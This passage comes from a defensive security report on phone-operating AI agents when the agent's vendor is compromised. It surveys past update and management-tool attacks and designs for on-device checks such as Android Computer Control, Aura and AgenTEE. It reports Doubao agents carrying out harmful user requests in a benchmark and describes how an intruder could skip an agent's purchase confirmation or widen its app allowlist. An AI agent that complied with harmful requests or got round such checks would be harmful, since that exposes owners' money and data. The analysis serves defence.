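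OpenAI hired an outside firm to help investigate and found no misuse of the keys and no changes to its published software. The wider attack also involved packages tied to several other AI companies, according to The Record's *OpenAI asks macOS users to update TanStack npm*. The notice does not specify whether the Android key was one that phones check or only an upload key, which Google could have reset.

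Neither incident compromised an entire fleet of devices. But the attackers did not need to break into OpenAI directly, because its developers' machines fetched the malware along with ordinary code. An agent vendor runs the same risk if machines like these can reach its signing keys.

### Why recovery is slow

A vendor can recover from a compromised signing key fastest when its own servers check the signatures. After Microsoft invalidated the key that Storm-0558 was using, the group almost immediately turned to phishing to try to regain access. When millions of separate devices check the signatures, the vendor has to make each one stop accepting the key.

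Revoking a key can also block good software. OpenAI gave Mac users about 30 days to update after each incident, because revoking the certificate immediately might have made macOS refuse new downloads and first launches of its genuine older apps. It could wait because it had worked with Apple to stop new notarisations under the old certificate. Notarisation is a separate Apple check, and macOS blocks apps without it unless the user overrides the warning, so a thief with OpenAI's certificate would still have needed either notarisation or a user who overrode the warning.

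In April 2026 an intruder infected the computer of a support analyst at the certificate company DigiCert and obtained code-signing certificates meant for its customers, according to *DigiCert: Misissued code signing certificates*, a forum copy of the company's account. On 3 May Microsoft's antivirus program wrongly classified two of DigiCert's root certificates, on which many other certificates depend, as malware. Airlock Digital's *When Certificate Trust Fails* reports that the program removed them from Windows computers and disrupted the affected systems. Microsoft corrected the error in a later update.

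On Android, the vendor of an ordinary agent app has to replace a stolen signing key by sending an update in which the old key authorises the new one. Because the thief also has the old key, a malicious update would be just as valid on any phone that has not yet installed the vendor's update. If the malicious update arrived first with a very high version number, Android would refuse the vendor's later releases as out of date. The thief could also use the old key to authorise a new one that the vendor does not have.

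The owner would then have to remove the app and lose its data. An agent built into the system is harder to remove, because owners can usually only disable it or return it to the factory version. A malicious agent that can tap the screen could also cancel the owner's attempt to remove it. The vendor could make its servers reject the compromised version, but that would not help if the malicious update received commands from the thief's server.

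Some phones will never receive the repair. Suppose that one million phones in a fleet of ten million no longer get updates, and that half of the other phones still waiting for the repair install it each week. After t days, the number still accepting the stolen key is:

Phones exposed = 1,000,000 + 9,000,000 × (1/2)^(t/7)

About 1.46 million phones remain exposed after 30 days, and about 1.02 million after 60 days. The number then barely falls, because nearly all the remaining phones are unsupported. Phones that are switched off or offline are a temporary problem, provided they contact the vendor before they contact the thief.

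Phones running older versions of Android miss some improvements in app signing even when they still receive app updates. Under the Android Open Source Project's *APK signature scheme v3.1*, phones with Android 13 or later use an app's new signing key, while older phones ignore it and keep using the original. The project's *APK signature scheme v3.2* adds a second signature designed to resist attacks by quantum computers, but only Android 17 and later versions check it.

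Keys in the operating system are harder still to replace. A phone accepts a stolen platform key until it gets new system software, so a model that its maker no longer supports will accept that key for as long as anyone uses the phone. If the stolen key is the one that signs system updates, the maker normally has to sign the fix with that key, because it is the only one the phones accept for updates.

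## Past mass compromises through updates and management tools

Since 2017, intruders have repeatedly taken over update services or management consoles and used them to attack the devices they served. These cases are the closest precedents for what might happen to a fleet of agent-operated phones, and the harm varied enormously. In one, the intruders got malicious software onto more than two million computers and then attacked 40 of them. In another, they erased tens of thousands of devices in about three hours.

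This section compares the cases by reach, harm and time to detection. A device is within reach if the intruders delivered something to it or could have done so. It is harmed if they then erase it, lock it, steal from it or misuse it. A computer that received a malicious update but had no further contact from the intruders counts as within reach but unharmed, although its owner still had to clean it. Time to detection runs from the first malicious update or command until a defender recognised it.

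### Updates on computers

The most expensive case began with M.E.Doc, accounting software that Ukrainian companies use to file taxes. It ran on about a million computers. Intruders took over its update server and, from April 2017, added a backdoor to some updates. On 27 June they used the backdoor to release NotPetya, which posed as ransomware but destroyed data permanently. The United States and Britain blamed Russia's military, and Russia denied responsibility.

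Microsoft recorded NotPetya attacks on more than 12,500 machines in Ukraine on the first day, and infections in 64 other countries. The true total was much higher, since the shipping company Maersk later said it had reinstalled 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers on its own network. NotPetya copied itself from computer to computer within a company's network, so it also destroyed machines that had never run M.E.Doc. Nobody had noticed the backdoor in M.E.Doc in the ten weeks before the attack. Ukrainian police seized M.E.Doc's servers on 4 July, a week after the attack.

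That same summer, intruders altered a release of CCleaner, a free program for tidying up Windows computers, before its maker, Piriform, signed it. 2.27 million people installed the altered version. Avast, the security company that had just bought Piriform, later examined the server the intruders used to control the infected machines. About 1.65 million computers had contacted the server, but it had sent a second, more powerful program to only 40 of them, mostly at technology and telecommunications companies. Another security firm alerted Avast four weeks after the release, and Avast and the police took the server offline three days later.

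Between June and November 2018, attackers distributed malicious versions of the computer maker ASUS's update program, signed with the company's genuine certificates. The security company Kaspersky discovered the operation in January 2019 and named it ShadowHammer. Kaspersky found the malicious program on 57,000 of its customers' computers and estimated that more than a million people had received it. The attackers had chosen their victims in advance. The program compared each computer's hardware address with a built-in list and did nothing further unless it found a match. Kaspersky recovered about 600 addresses from such lists. ASUS said the attack affected only a small number of devices, and it released a clean version with extra checks.

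SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that companies and governments use to monitor their networks. In March 2020, it began distributing versions that intruders had altered, and fewer than 18,000 customers installed them. The White House later counted nine US government agencies and about 100 companies where the intruders had gone further than getting the altered software installed. It blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service, which denied involvement.

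The security company FireEye, itself a victim, discovered the operation in December after its staff investigated a second phone that someone had registered for an employee's login checks. FireEye, Microsoft and the domain company GoDaddy then took control of a web address that the malware depended on and used it to switch off many copies of the malware.

In June 2025 hackers, probably working for the Chinese state, broke into the shared server that hosted the website of Notepad++, a free text editor popular with programmers. According to Help Net Security's *How state-sponsored attackers hijacked Notepad++ updates*, they intercepted and redirected update requests from selected users only. Those users' computers accepted the malicious updates because older versions of the editor did not check them properly.

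Kaspersky's *The Notepad++ supply chain attack* (2026) reports attacks between July and October on about a dozen computers belonging to a government organisation in the Philippines, a financial organisation in El Salvador, an IT company in Vietnam, and individuals in three countries. Kaspersky sees only its own customers' computers, so there were probably more. The attacks began to become public in early December, when the researcher Kevin Beaumont said he knew of three organisations with break-ins that had started with Notepad++. The intruders kept some access until December. The developers moved to another hosting company and tightened the editor's checks on updates.

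### Updates on phones and tablets

A fault in phone-update software can affect phones from several brands even if no one hacks the vendor. In 2016 the security firm Kryptowire found that software from Adups, a Chinese company that delivered updates for many phone makers, was copying text messages from phones sold in the United States by BLU. BLU counted 120,000 affected phones, while Adups advertised that its software ran on more than 700 million devices. Adups' lawyer called the data collection on BLU's phones a mistake, according to Fortune (2016). BLU said that Adups' software had since updated itself and no longer collected the data.

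In early April 2021, owners of older phones from the German maker Gigaset found unwanted apps that opened browser windows full of ads. Some phones also sent messages their owners hadn't written. Intruders had taken over an update server that another company ran for Gigaset. Gigaset offered an automatic clean-up and said the other company had stopped the infections by 7 April, about a week after the first complaints. Gigaset did not say how many phones had received the malware.

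In February 2026, Kaspersky described Keenadu, a backdoor in Android tablets. Its report *Divide and conquer* traces the backdoor to a malicious component in the source code for the tablets' system software. The manufacturers may have built and signed that software without knowing about the component. Kaspersky inferred this from the valid signatures on every infected version it examined from the maker Alldocube. An intruder who controlled only an update server could not have produced those signatures.

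Some owners got the Keenadu backdoor by installing an update. The original software for one Alldocube tablet, released in November 2023, was clean, but every later version up to May 2024 contained the backdoor. Another Alldocube model had it as early as August 2023, two and a half years before Kaspersky's report. Keenadu downloaded nothing harmful until about two and a half months after activation, which helped to hide it.

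Android's separation between apps gave no protection, because Keenadu loaded itself into every app the owner opened. It could also grant any permission to any app. Yet its operators mostly used this power for advertising fraud. Its modules clicked on ads, claimed payment for new app installations and redirected searches. Some owners also complained that their tablets had put goods in their online shopping carts. The Record, citing Kaspersky's figures, reported that more than 13,700 people had encountered Keenadu or its modules. Alldocube said it would issue updates for some older devices, according to Notebookcheck. Kaspersky found no infection in the new versions the company sent it.

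### Remote-management tools

Kaseya makes VSA, a remote-management tool that IT service firms use to look after their customers' computers. On 2 July 2021 the criminal group REvil used a flaw in VSA to install ransomware, which locks a computer's files until the owner pays. REvil attacked copies of VSA that the IT firms ran on their own servers. Kaseya said the group broke into fewer than 60 of its more than 35,000 customers. Through those customers, the group hit fewer than 1,500 of the 800,000 to one million businesses that Kaseya's customers served. One victim, the Swedish supermarket chain Coop, had to close most of its 800 stores because the tills stopped working.

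Kaseya learned of the attack the same day. Within an hour it shut down its hosted VSA service, which REvil had not attacked, and told customers to switch off the VSA servers they ran themselves. REvil claimed to have infected more than a million computers and demanded $70 million to unlock them all.

On 11 March 2026, attackers erased devices across Stryker, an American medical-technology company, apparently with the "remote wipe" command in Microsoft Intune, which administrators normally use on lost or retired devices. Krebs on Security (2026) attributes this account to a source with knowledge of the attack. Cisco's security researchers also thought the attackers had probably got into Stryker's Intune console, according to TechTarget's *CISA urges companies to bolster Microsoft Intune systems after Stryker cyberattack*. Analysts stressed that no one had breached Intune itself, McCann (2026)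 reported in *Stryker Cyberattackers Used Microsoft Intune to Wipe Thousands of Devices*. The attackers had apparently gained an administrator's access and used the tool as designed.

Sources cited by BleepingComputer put the damage at Stryker at about 80,000 devices in roughly three hours. Handala, a group linked to Iranian intelligence, claimed to have hit more than 200,000 systems, servers and mobile devices. Stryker has 56,000 employees, so the lower figure comes to about 1.4 devices per person and the higher one to 3.6. The lower figure is more plausible for phones and laptops, and Handala had a reason to exaggerate, but Stryker has not given its own count.

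Some of the devices belonged to employees. An Irish worker quoted by Krebs on Security said the attack had erased the personal phones of "anyone with Microsoft Outlook" on them. Those employees had let Stryker manage their phones so that they could read work email. The attackers gained the control that employees had given Stryker, much as an intruder at an agent vendor would gain permissions that owners had granted for other reasons.

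Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026) at first reported no sign of malware. On 23 March it added that the attackers had used a malicious file to hide their activity, but that the file could not spread. The company said its staff and outside experts had regained access and removed the intruders. By then, shipping delays had forced some patients with personalised implants to reschedule. MedTech Dive reported that manufacturing, ordering and distribution were back to normal about a month after the attack, and that the attack materially affected Stryker's first-quarter results. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2026), urged other organisations to require a second administrator's approval before anyone can erase devices.

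The attack on ConnectWise in October 2026 differed in that AI agents did much of the work. ConnectWise's Cloud Backup service copies customers' data out of Microsoft 365, so it needs standing access to their accounts. The attackers stole credentials belonging to the service and could use them wherever a customer had installed it, according to Greig (2026), in *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents*. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) attributes the operation to Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese government. ARTEX, which coordinates the agents, is a security-testing tool that its developer published for anyone to use.

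Kapko (2026) reported in *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group* that Storm-0940 reached more than 2,250 tenants, which are organisations' separate areas within Microsoft's cloud. In some tenants, the agents then explored the organisation's directory, changed credentials so that they could return, and altered privileges. Microsoft did not say how many tenants the group compromised.

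The group began targeting ConnectWise on 15 October. The company shut down the affected services two days later, after Microsoft and others had warned of the attack. Jones (2026) reported in *ConnectWise suspends Cloud Backup service as hacker targets Microsoft 365 users* that IT firms using ConnectWise's products also said an attacker was entering tenants with compromised credentials. ConnectWise began restoring the services in phases on 21 October.

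Google's Find Hub service lets people locate a lost phone and erase it remotely. In 2025 the North Korean hacking group Konni used it to erase Android phones and tablets in South Korea. The security company Genians called this the first confirmed case of state-backed hackers taking over Google accounts and then using the service to track and erase devices. The attacks followed about a year of undetected activity, according to CyberInsider, and the group also used its victims' messaging accounts to spread malware.

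Google told Android Authority that the attack had not exploited any flaw in Android or Find Hub, and that the hackers had needed malware on a PC to steal each victim's Google password. Both points are correct, and they explain why this was not a fleet-scale compromise. Konni had to steal the accounts one by one. Someone who could issue the same command from inside Google could erase many phones without stealing any accounts, unless each phone asked for its owner's PIN first. Genians recommended a roughly similar check.

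### CrowdStrike's faulty update

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs with deep access to Windows. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it sent out a faulty configuration file that made computers crash, and crash again whenever they restarted. CrowdStrike withdrew the file 78 minutes later. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows devices had crashed, less than 1% of the world total. The crashes grounded flights and disrupted hospitals and banks.

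Withdrawing the file protected the computers that had not yet received it but did not repair the others. Many of those were stuck in a reboot loop and could not download the correction, so someone had to fix each one in person. No attacker was involved, but the outage is the best measurement of how fast a vendor's mistake can spread through an ordinary update channel.

### Reach and harm compared

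| Case | What failed | Within reach | Harmed | Time to detection | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M.E.Doc, 2017 | Update server | About 1 million computers, plus others on their networks | No full count; at least tens of thousands | Ten weeks for the hidden entrance; the destruction was obvious at once | Nothing in time; police seized the servers a week later |
| CCleaner, 2017 | Software before signing | 2.27 million users | 40 computers | Four weeks | Avast and police took down the intruders' server |
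| ASUS, 2018 | Update service and signing | Over 1 million users (estimate) | About 600 known targets at most | About seven months | The intruders had stopped; ASUS issued a clean version |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Software before signing | Fewer than 18,000 customers | About 110 organisations | About nine months | Defenders took over a web address the malware needed |
| Notepad++, 2025 | Web host | No public figure | About a dozen machines seen by Kaspersky | Over four months | New host and stricter update checks |
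| Adups, 2016 | Update software; no break-in | Over 700 million devices (company's claim) | 120,000 BLU phones | No public figure | Another update |
| Gigaset, 2021 | Contractor's update server | No public figure | No public figure | Days | The contractor stopped the infections |
| Keenadu, 2023–2026 | Source code of tablet software | Over 13,700 users seen by Kaspersky | No separate count | Up to two and a half years | Clean versions for some models |
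| Kaseya, 2021 | Flaw in customers' VSA servers | 800,000 to 1 million businesses | Fewer than 1,500 businesses | Hours | Customers switched off their servers |
| Stryker, 2026 | Intune administrator's access | No public figure | About 80,000 devices (press sources) or over 200,000 (attackers) | Hours | Stryker removed the intruders, after the erasures |
| Find Hub, 2025 | Individual Google accounts | Devices on the stolen accounts | No public figure | About a year for the intrusion | No public account |
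| ConnectWise, 2026 | Backup service's credentials | Over 2,250 tenants | No public figure | About two days | ConnectWise shut the services down |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Faulty configuration file; no attacker | Computers online during 78 minutes | 8.5 million computers | About an hour | CrowdStrike withdrew the file |

The spies harmed about one in 57,000 of the computers they could reach through CCleaner, at most one in 1,700 through ASUS and about one in 165 through SolarWinds. They stayed hidden for weeks or months.

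The destructive attackers acted within hours, but they did not always harm nearly everyone they could reach. REvil harmed at most about one in 530 of the businesses within Kaseya's wider reach, which is a smaller share than the SolarWinds spies harmed. The share is harder to establish for the other two attacks, because Stryker has not said how many devices its Intune console managed and NotPetya spread far beyond M.E.Doc's customers.

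REvil had to attack each IT firm's Kaseya server separately, and Kaseya's warning led many firms to switch theirs off. These obstacles, rather than restraint by REvil, spared the other firms. Once REvil controlled a server, it could send the same ransomware to every computer that server managed. A destructive attacker thus tends to harm everything it can reach, and at Kaseya the separate servers limited that reach. A phone agent with a single cloud backend has no such division unless the vendor creates one.

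### Whether aims or labour kept the harm small

A spy agency might attack 40 computers out of two million because it wants only those 40, or because it lacks the staff to exploit more. The reason matters for phone agents because an agent could do the work of the missing staff, but would not directly change what the attacker wants.

ShadowHammer is the clearest evidence that the intruders' aims, not their abilities, limited the damage. They wrote a list of targets into the program, but with no more work they could have left out the list and erased every computer that received it. The CCleaner intruders had a working connection to 1.65 million machines and automatically skipped nearly all of them.

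Spies have a further reason to hold back, because each additional victim makes discovery more likely. Suppose each victim independently has a 1% chance of noticing the break-in during the operation. The chance that none of n victims notices is then 0.99ⁿ, which is 67% for 40 victims, 37% for 100 and 0.2% for 600. For SolarWinds' 18,000 customers it would be practically zero, however many staff the intruders had. Kaspersky explains the Notepad++ attack in much the same way, saying that the intruders delivered their malware selectively to avoid losing their route into valuable organisations. Storm-0558 also seems to have chosen its victims carefully for this reason.

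The SolarWinds compromise suggests that skilled labour limited how many victims the intruders could exploit. They worked by hand inside each organisation they chose and tailored their tools to it. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, estimated that at least 1,000 engineers had worked on the operation. As a purely illustrative figure, suppose each victim took 200 hours of skilled work. The 110 chosen victims would then take 22,000 hours, or about 11 people for a year. All 18,000 organisations that received the compromised update would take 3.6 million hours, or 1,800 people for a year. Even an agency that wanted to exploit all of them could not easily have found that many skilled people.

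Keenadu's operators also seem to have made less money than they could have. They had almost unlimited control of each tablet but mostly earned small sums from advertising fraud. They may have chosen it because it took less work, since clicking on an advertisement works the same way on every device, while emptying bank accounts means dealing with different apps and security checks. Caution could explain the choice equally well, because advertising fraud is less likely to interest the police.

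ConnectWise is the first of these cases in which attackers had cheap labour from agents. Microsoft said that agents can work around the clock and try several ways in at once, according to Greig. In several break-ins across the wider campaign, the group went from choosing a target to holding privileged access in under three hours. The group normally steals data, yet it pursued hundreds of organisations in more than a dozen sectors. This fits the idea that labour used to be a limit, but it is far from proof, because most of the group's attempts failed and nobody has published the number of tenants it compromised.

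Agents let Storm-0940 attack more victims at once, but not secretly. Before the ConnectWise attack, it tried so many passwords that Microsoft recorded more than 151,000 failed logins in four days, peaking at 2,900 a minute, as Kapko reports. ConnectWise then shut down its services within about two days of the attack, whereas the SolarWinds intruders went undetected for nine months.

Attackers' aims and the labour available to them therefore both mattered, to different degrees. Cheap labour would probably lead spies to target more people, but not everyone, because each additional victim still adds to the risk of discovery. Criminals who want money quickly have less reason to limit their targets. Cheap labour may also change attackers' aims over time, since an agency that could read a million people's messages for the cost of some computing might start wanting to.

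### How the comparison applies to phone agents

In all these cases, the harm that spread quickly, such as erasing disks, locking files or crashing Windows, took the same few instructions on every machine. Harm that required judgement, such as finding the valuable documents in a ministry's network, was limited to a small number of victims. Phone agents could let an attacker do this second kind of harm on many phones at once, because they can cope with unfamiliar screens. An attacker would need that ability to make payments through dozens of different banking apps.

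Storm-0940 had to bring its own agents and get them into each tenant. If an intruder compromised a phone-agent vendor, the agents would already be on the phones with the permissions they need. Gemini would often have already operated the apps the intruder wants to use.

Phones are also better targets than most of the computers in the table. They hold payment apps and receive the one-time codes that banks and email services send to stop anyone who has stolen only a password from logging in. FireEye caught the SolarWinds intruders because they had to register a second phone on an employee's account to pass a check of this kind. Intruders who could operate the employee's own phone might not have needed to register another.

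An attacker who made a million payments from compromised phones would still need many accounts to receive the money and people to withdraw it before the banks reacted. An agent on the victim's phone would do little to help with either. Sending false messages, posting propaganda, copying private photos and deleting files don't require such accounts or people, so an attacker could do them across a whole fleet of phones more easily than stealing money.

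Android keeps apps separate from one another, which gives phones an advantage over the computers that NotPetya destroyed. One phone does not normally accept software from another phone nearby, so the damage would not spread beyond the fleet in the same way. An agent that works through the screen also cannot copy a banking app's stored keys. The separation helps less the deeper the compromised software sits in the system. Keenadu ran inside the system software, which made the separation meaningless. A session confined to a few approved apps leaves most of it intact. `INJECT_EVENTS` falls in between because it lets an agent act in any app without giving it the app's stored data.

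The vendor can stop every running phone-agent task at once by shutting down its backend. CrowdStrike was in a worse position because its error kept doing damage on machines that could no longer reach the company. But a shutdown works only if the vendor notices the problem and the intruders have not locked it out or moved the phones to their own server.

A switch-off also has to come early. Stryker's attackers erased about 440 devices a minute, if the lower figure is right, and CrowdStrike's file crashed an average of about 109,000 a minute. The hypothetical backend intruder who gets through 1,000 phones a second would reach 60,000 a minute. CrowdStrike took 78 minutes to withdraw an update it had not meant to send, even though no attacker was trying to keep it in place and customers could see their screens turn blue. Victims of an agent working on a virtual display would have much less to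 notice. A switch-off also does not reverse a payment or unsend a message.

None of the cases in the table involved a phone agent, and the nearest parallel, the break-in at Doublespeed, affected phones that the company owned. This is only slightly reassuring because phone agents are so new. By early December 2026, Doubao's assistant and Gemini's task automation had been operating for a combined total of about 1.75 years. If each vendor suffered one fleet-scale compromise a year on average, independently and at random, there would still be a 17% chance of seeing none in that time. The record so far is long enough to rule out monthly compromises, but too short to rule out one every few years.

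## Checks on the phone that the vendor cannot override

An intruder who controls an agent's vendor can switch off any safeguard that runs on the vendor's servers. A safeguard on the phone can keep working only if the intruder can't change it from those servers or replace it with an update. On-device policy enforcement is a check on the phone that allows or refuses each agent action by fixed rules, regardless of the model's output or the server's commands.

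### The reference monitor and the independence condition

The usual standard for such a check comes from an October 1972 security study by James P. Anderson & Co. for the US Air Force. According to *Rationale Behind the Evaluation Classes*, a chapter of a later US government standard, the study introduced the "reference monitor", which enforces the rules about who may access what on a computer. The modern official wording, reproduced in CSF Tools' *AC-25*, requires the monitor to be tamperproof, always invoked, and small enough to analyse and test completely.

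On a phone, "always invoked" means that every tap, swipe, text entry and app launch passes through the check. If the agent also had an accessibility service, an intruder could use it to bypass a check that covered only the agent's main route. "Tamperproof" means, among other things, that the agent can't open the settings and turn the check off. The size requirement counts against using a large language model as the judge, because nobody can test all its possible answers.

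Protecting against a compromised vendor also requires that whoever controls the agent cannot change the check or its rules. A vendor could ship an excellent monitor inside the agent app, but someone with the app's signing key could replace both in one update. The rules need the same protection as the code, because otherwise the vendor's server could raise a spending limit from $50 to $10,000 and the phone would correctly enforce the new limit.

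Suppose the agent's vendor has a one-in-1,000 chance of being compromised in a given year, as in the earlier examples, and the company maintaining the check has the same chance. If the two risks are independent, both companies would be compromised in the same year about once in a million years. If one company maintains both the agent and the check through the same systems, a single break-in defeats both, and the chance is again one in 1,000. The one-in-a-million figure also understates the risk from a government willing to attack both companies.

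### One payment through an independent check

In this hypothetical example, an owner asks the agent to send Maria $40 for dinner while an intruder controls the agent's backend. The phone maker supplies the phone's check on the agent, and the agent's vendor cannot update it.

1. The owner presses a button and speaks the request. The check records that the owner has started a task. It gets this from the button, not from the agent.
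2. The agent asks to open the payment app. The check confirms that the app has the genuine signing certificate and that the owner lets the agent use it.
3. The agent works through the app. The intruder substitutes another account for Maria's and changes $40 to $400. These taps look like any others, so the check allows them.
4. The agent presses "Send". Before any money moves, the payment app gives the check the amount and the recipient. The owner's rules require approval for payments above $50 and for all new recipients.
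5. The phone displays its own dialog with the real amount and recipient. The agent cannot tap this dialog, and the owner refuses.
6. The intruder sends a command to raise the limit to $500. The check rejects it, because only the owner can change the rules, by entering a PIN.

The fourth step is the hardest to build. A check that receives only taps can record that the agent touched the point (500, 900), but not that the touch sends $400 to a stranger. Either the payment app has to supply that information, or the check has to read the screen itself.

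### What Android checks when Gemini acts

Android's Computer Control framework, the session system Gemini uses to book a taxi, already has parts of this design. A developer who blogs as utzcoz analysed its published source code and found that the checks run in Android's system server, separate from the assistant's app. When an assistant requests a session, Android confirms that the assistant has the right permission and signing certificate, that the owner has consented, and that the phone is unlocked. It then creates a virtual display with its own virtual touchscreen and keyboard, and the assistant has to work through these.

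If phones run the code as published, the lock check would prevent an intruder in Google's backend from opening a new session on a phone that is locked overnight, even if the owner had chosen "Always allow". The check may not protect a phone with a session already open, because the assistant can ask for the virtual display to stay unlocked after the phone itself locks, according to Android Authority's *Android’s new Computer Control feature shows the Rabbit R1 was ahead* (2025).

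Android can also confine a session to certain apps, so that an agent booking a taxi can't open the owner's banking app. utzcoz found that Android always keeps its own permission screens out of the session, so the agent can't grant itself permissions by tapping "Allow". Doubao's `INJECT_EVENTS` permission has no such boundary.

How firmly Android confines a session depends on its settings. A copy of the code hosted by e Foundation has a strict policy and a relaxed one, each with its own switch. Anyone who can change those switches on a phone can loosen the limits on a session without changing the agent. Komsiyski's *Allow launching applications not pre-declared in ComputerControlSession* also made an exception to the strict policy, letting assistants open apps that they had not named when they requested the session. He described this as a temporary change to support more apps until Android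 could ask for consent app by app. Google later promised owners a setting for individual apps by the end of 2026.

Android doesn't check what a tap will do inside an allowed app. The component that handles the session's taps, screenshots and app launches is only 777 lines long by utzcoz's count. Experts could inspect it thoroughly, although it relies on much larger parts of Android. This component could enforce a rule about payments. For now, Android's published checks apply to sessions and apps, and none allows one button while refusing another.

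The request to confirm a purchase therefore comes from Gemini. Google's developer guide leaves it to the assistant to hand control back to the user for a transaction, and Google's security post describes Gemini as "designed to require" confirmation before purchases. But an intruder who had changed the model, or was sending commands in its place, could skip the handover.

Android also gives owners ways to notice what an agent is doing, though none of them blocks an action. While Gemini works, a notification stays on the screen and the owner can't dismiss it. *Android 17 QPR2 Beta 4 puts AI agents under supervision* (Mehta and AssembleDebug, 2026) reports a new settings page that lists the agents on the phone, including those from other companies. Google also planned a history of the assistants that were active in the past 24 hours and the apps they used, so an owner who checked it on Monday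 would not see Friday's activity.

### The list of apps that Google supplies

Gemini can operate only the apps on a list, which shows how a phone can enforce a rule and still depend on the vendor. *Google's hidden list of 134 apps that support Gemini task automation* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that the list had 114 apps on 12 November 2026 for phones with the stable version of Android 17. Phones with an experimental version had the same 114 and 20 more for testing. Each entry pairs an app's name with its signing certificate.

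On a Galaxy S26 Ultra, Gemini ordered food through the Indian delivery app Zomato, which is on the list, and stopped before the payment. Rival apps such as Swiggy and Zepto are not on it, so Gemini can't operate them. Siddiqui found the same list on two older Pixel phones that don't offer task automation, but not on phones with Android 16. This suggests that the list is part of Android, not the Gemini app.

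The certificates protect against fake apps. When Zou and colleagues installed a counterfeit WeChat and a counterfeit Gmail on a Doubao phone, the assistant opened them because it recognised apps by their icons and names. A counterfeit's certificate would not match the one on Google's list.

But Google sends the list to phones from its servers. An intruder who controlled only Gemini's backend would still be restricted by the list, but one who could also edit it could add a banking app under its genuine certificate. Android would then have to ask the owner before Gemini used that app for the first time, so the dialog might still stop the attack. An owner who had chosen "Always allow" might get no warning.

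The list also changes quickly. It had 106 apps on the previous version of Android 17 two days before Siddiqui counted 114. Speed is useful in an emergency, since Google could remove an app within hours if criminals were exploiting it. Phones could keep that benefit and avoid most of the danger by accepting removals from the server at once but accepting additions only in a system update or with the owner's approval. New apps would then take longer to arrive.

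An intruder could misuse many apps without changing the list. It includes taxi, shopping and food apps that can spend money, as well as Outlook, Teams and Slack, although Gemini can't yet operate some of the office apps directly.

### Who enforces Doubao's limits

ByteDance says its assistant does not act for the user in payments or identity checks, and the assistant refused to transfer money when Zou and colleagues asked it to. Android has no general rule for recognising a money transfer on the screen, so the refusal most likely came from ByteDance's model or the software around it. Someone who controlled either could remove the refusal.

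An app can mark a screen as secure, and Android then normally leaves it out of screenshots without involving ByteDance's servers. But if ByteDance's permission for capturing secure screens works as its name suggests, ByteDance could bypass this protection whenever it chose.

A ban on payments inside the agent also leaves other ways to lose money. In another test, Doubao forwarded a recent message to another contact at the user's request, without a warning, even though the message contained sensitive content such as a verification code. A thief with such a code might be able to approve a payment from a different device. An independent check would need rules for messages as well as payments.

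### Aura

Zou and colleagues designed a system called Aura to replace this arrangement. In Aura, no agent reads the whole screen. A System Agent interprets the owner's request and divides it into smaller jobs. Separate App Agents, such as one for the bank and one for the calendar, carry out the jobs through defined functions. All messages between the agents pass through the Agent Kernel, which acts as the reference monitor.

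Each agent carries an identity card signed by a central registry. The card limits what the agent may request. If a calculator requests the owner's contacts, the kernel refuses immediately. The card also lists the internet addresses the agent may contact, and the kernel blocks any other connection before data leaves the phone. These two checks are entirely rule-based, so an engineer could test them thoroughly.

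Other decisions require judgement. The kernel marks information from websites, other apps and the clipboard as "tainted". If the agent tries to use a tainted account number in a payment, the kernel stops and prompts the owner. Payments that pass this rule go to a language model called the Runtime Alignment Validator, which compares the action with the owner's original request and either allows it or requests confirmation.

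The team compared Aura with two versions of Doubao's assistant on 80 tasks, including 45 in which carrying out the instruction would have been harmful.

| System | Ordinary tasks completed | Harmful tasks carried out | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao, standard version | 26 of 35 (74.3%) | 19 of 45 (42.2%) | About 441 seconds |
| Doubao, Pro version | 27 of 35 (77.1%) | 18 of 45 (40.0%) | About 513 seconds |
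| Aura | 33 of 35 (94.3%) | 2 of 45 (4.4%) | About 69 seconds |

The paper's abstract gives Doubao's failure rate on harmful tasks as about 40%, but its introduction gives it as over 50%. The detailed results support the lower figure, although the rate did exceed 50% in some categories, such as bias. Aura's rate is also uncertain because there were only 45 harmful tasks. Its two failures are statistically consistent with a true rate of up to about 15%.

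The comparison also favours Aura in ways that have little to do with its kernel. Doubao had to navigate app screens, while Aura used Gemini 3 Flash on a simulated phone whose mock apps returned tidy data. The cleaner interface and the different model probably each account for some of the improvement, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects from that of the checks.

None of the 45 tasks involved a compromised vendor. Ten hid malicious instructions in material that the agent read, and both versions of Doubao resisted all ten. All of Doubao's failures came from the other 35, in which the user typically asked for something harmful or careless. In one, Doubao filled in the gaps in a memo about making an illegal chemical, and in another it posted a comment endorsing hate speech. The 4.4% figure therefore doesn't measure the chance that an intruder at a vendor would get past Aura.

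Aura's trust rules protect against hostile emails better than against hostile vendors. The kernel treats both what the owner types and data from the System Agent's internal state as verified, but an intruder at the vendor would control the System Agent. If the agent's model invented an account number, the number would be marked as trusted and pass the taint rule, and only the validator could detect that it wasn't Maria's. Zou and colleagues argue that the identity card would restrict even a compromised System Agent, and this is true of the card's fixed limits.

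Whether an agent's vendor can override the kernel depends largely on who signs it. Aura places the kernel in a trusted execution environment, a hardware-protected part of the processor isolated from the main operating system. The phone verifies the kernel's signature at start-up and turns off all agent functions if the check fails. But the signature comes from a vendor, and the makers of phones and operating systems help run the registry that issues the cards. If ZTE signed the kernel on a phone with ByteDance's agent, an intruder at ByteDance would face a check that ByteDance couldn't alter. On a Pixel, Google would probably sign both the kernel and the agent.

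### AgenTEE

Stronger isolation could protect a check from the rest of the phone. *AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) puts the agent, its model and the apps it uses into separate virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software. Special hardware prevents Android from reading or altering their memory. Firmware of about 27,000 lines enforces the separation. The paper compares this with about 300,000 lines for the hypervisor, the larger program that would otherwise have to be trustworthy. An independent check in its own virtual machine would come closer to the reference monitor's size requirement than one that depends on all of Android.

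AgenTEE contains no check that the vendor cannot override. It is designed to keep each company's secrets from the other companies and from the phone's operating system. After the phone proves that it has started the expected software, each company sends its model, prompt or code into its own virtual machine over an encrypted connection. A compromised vendor could send a malicious prompt the same way, and the hardware would protect that prompt from inspection.

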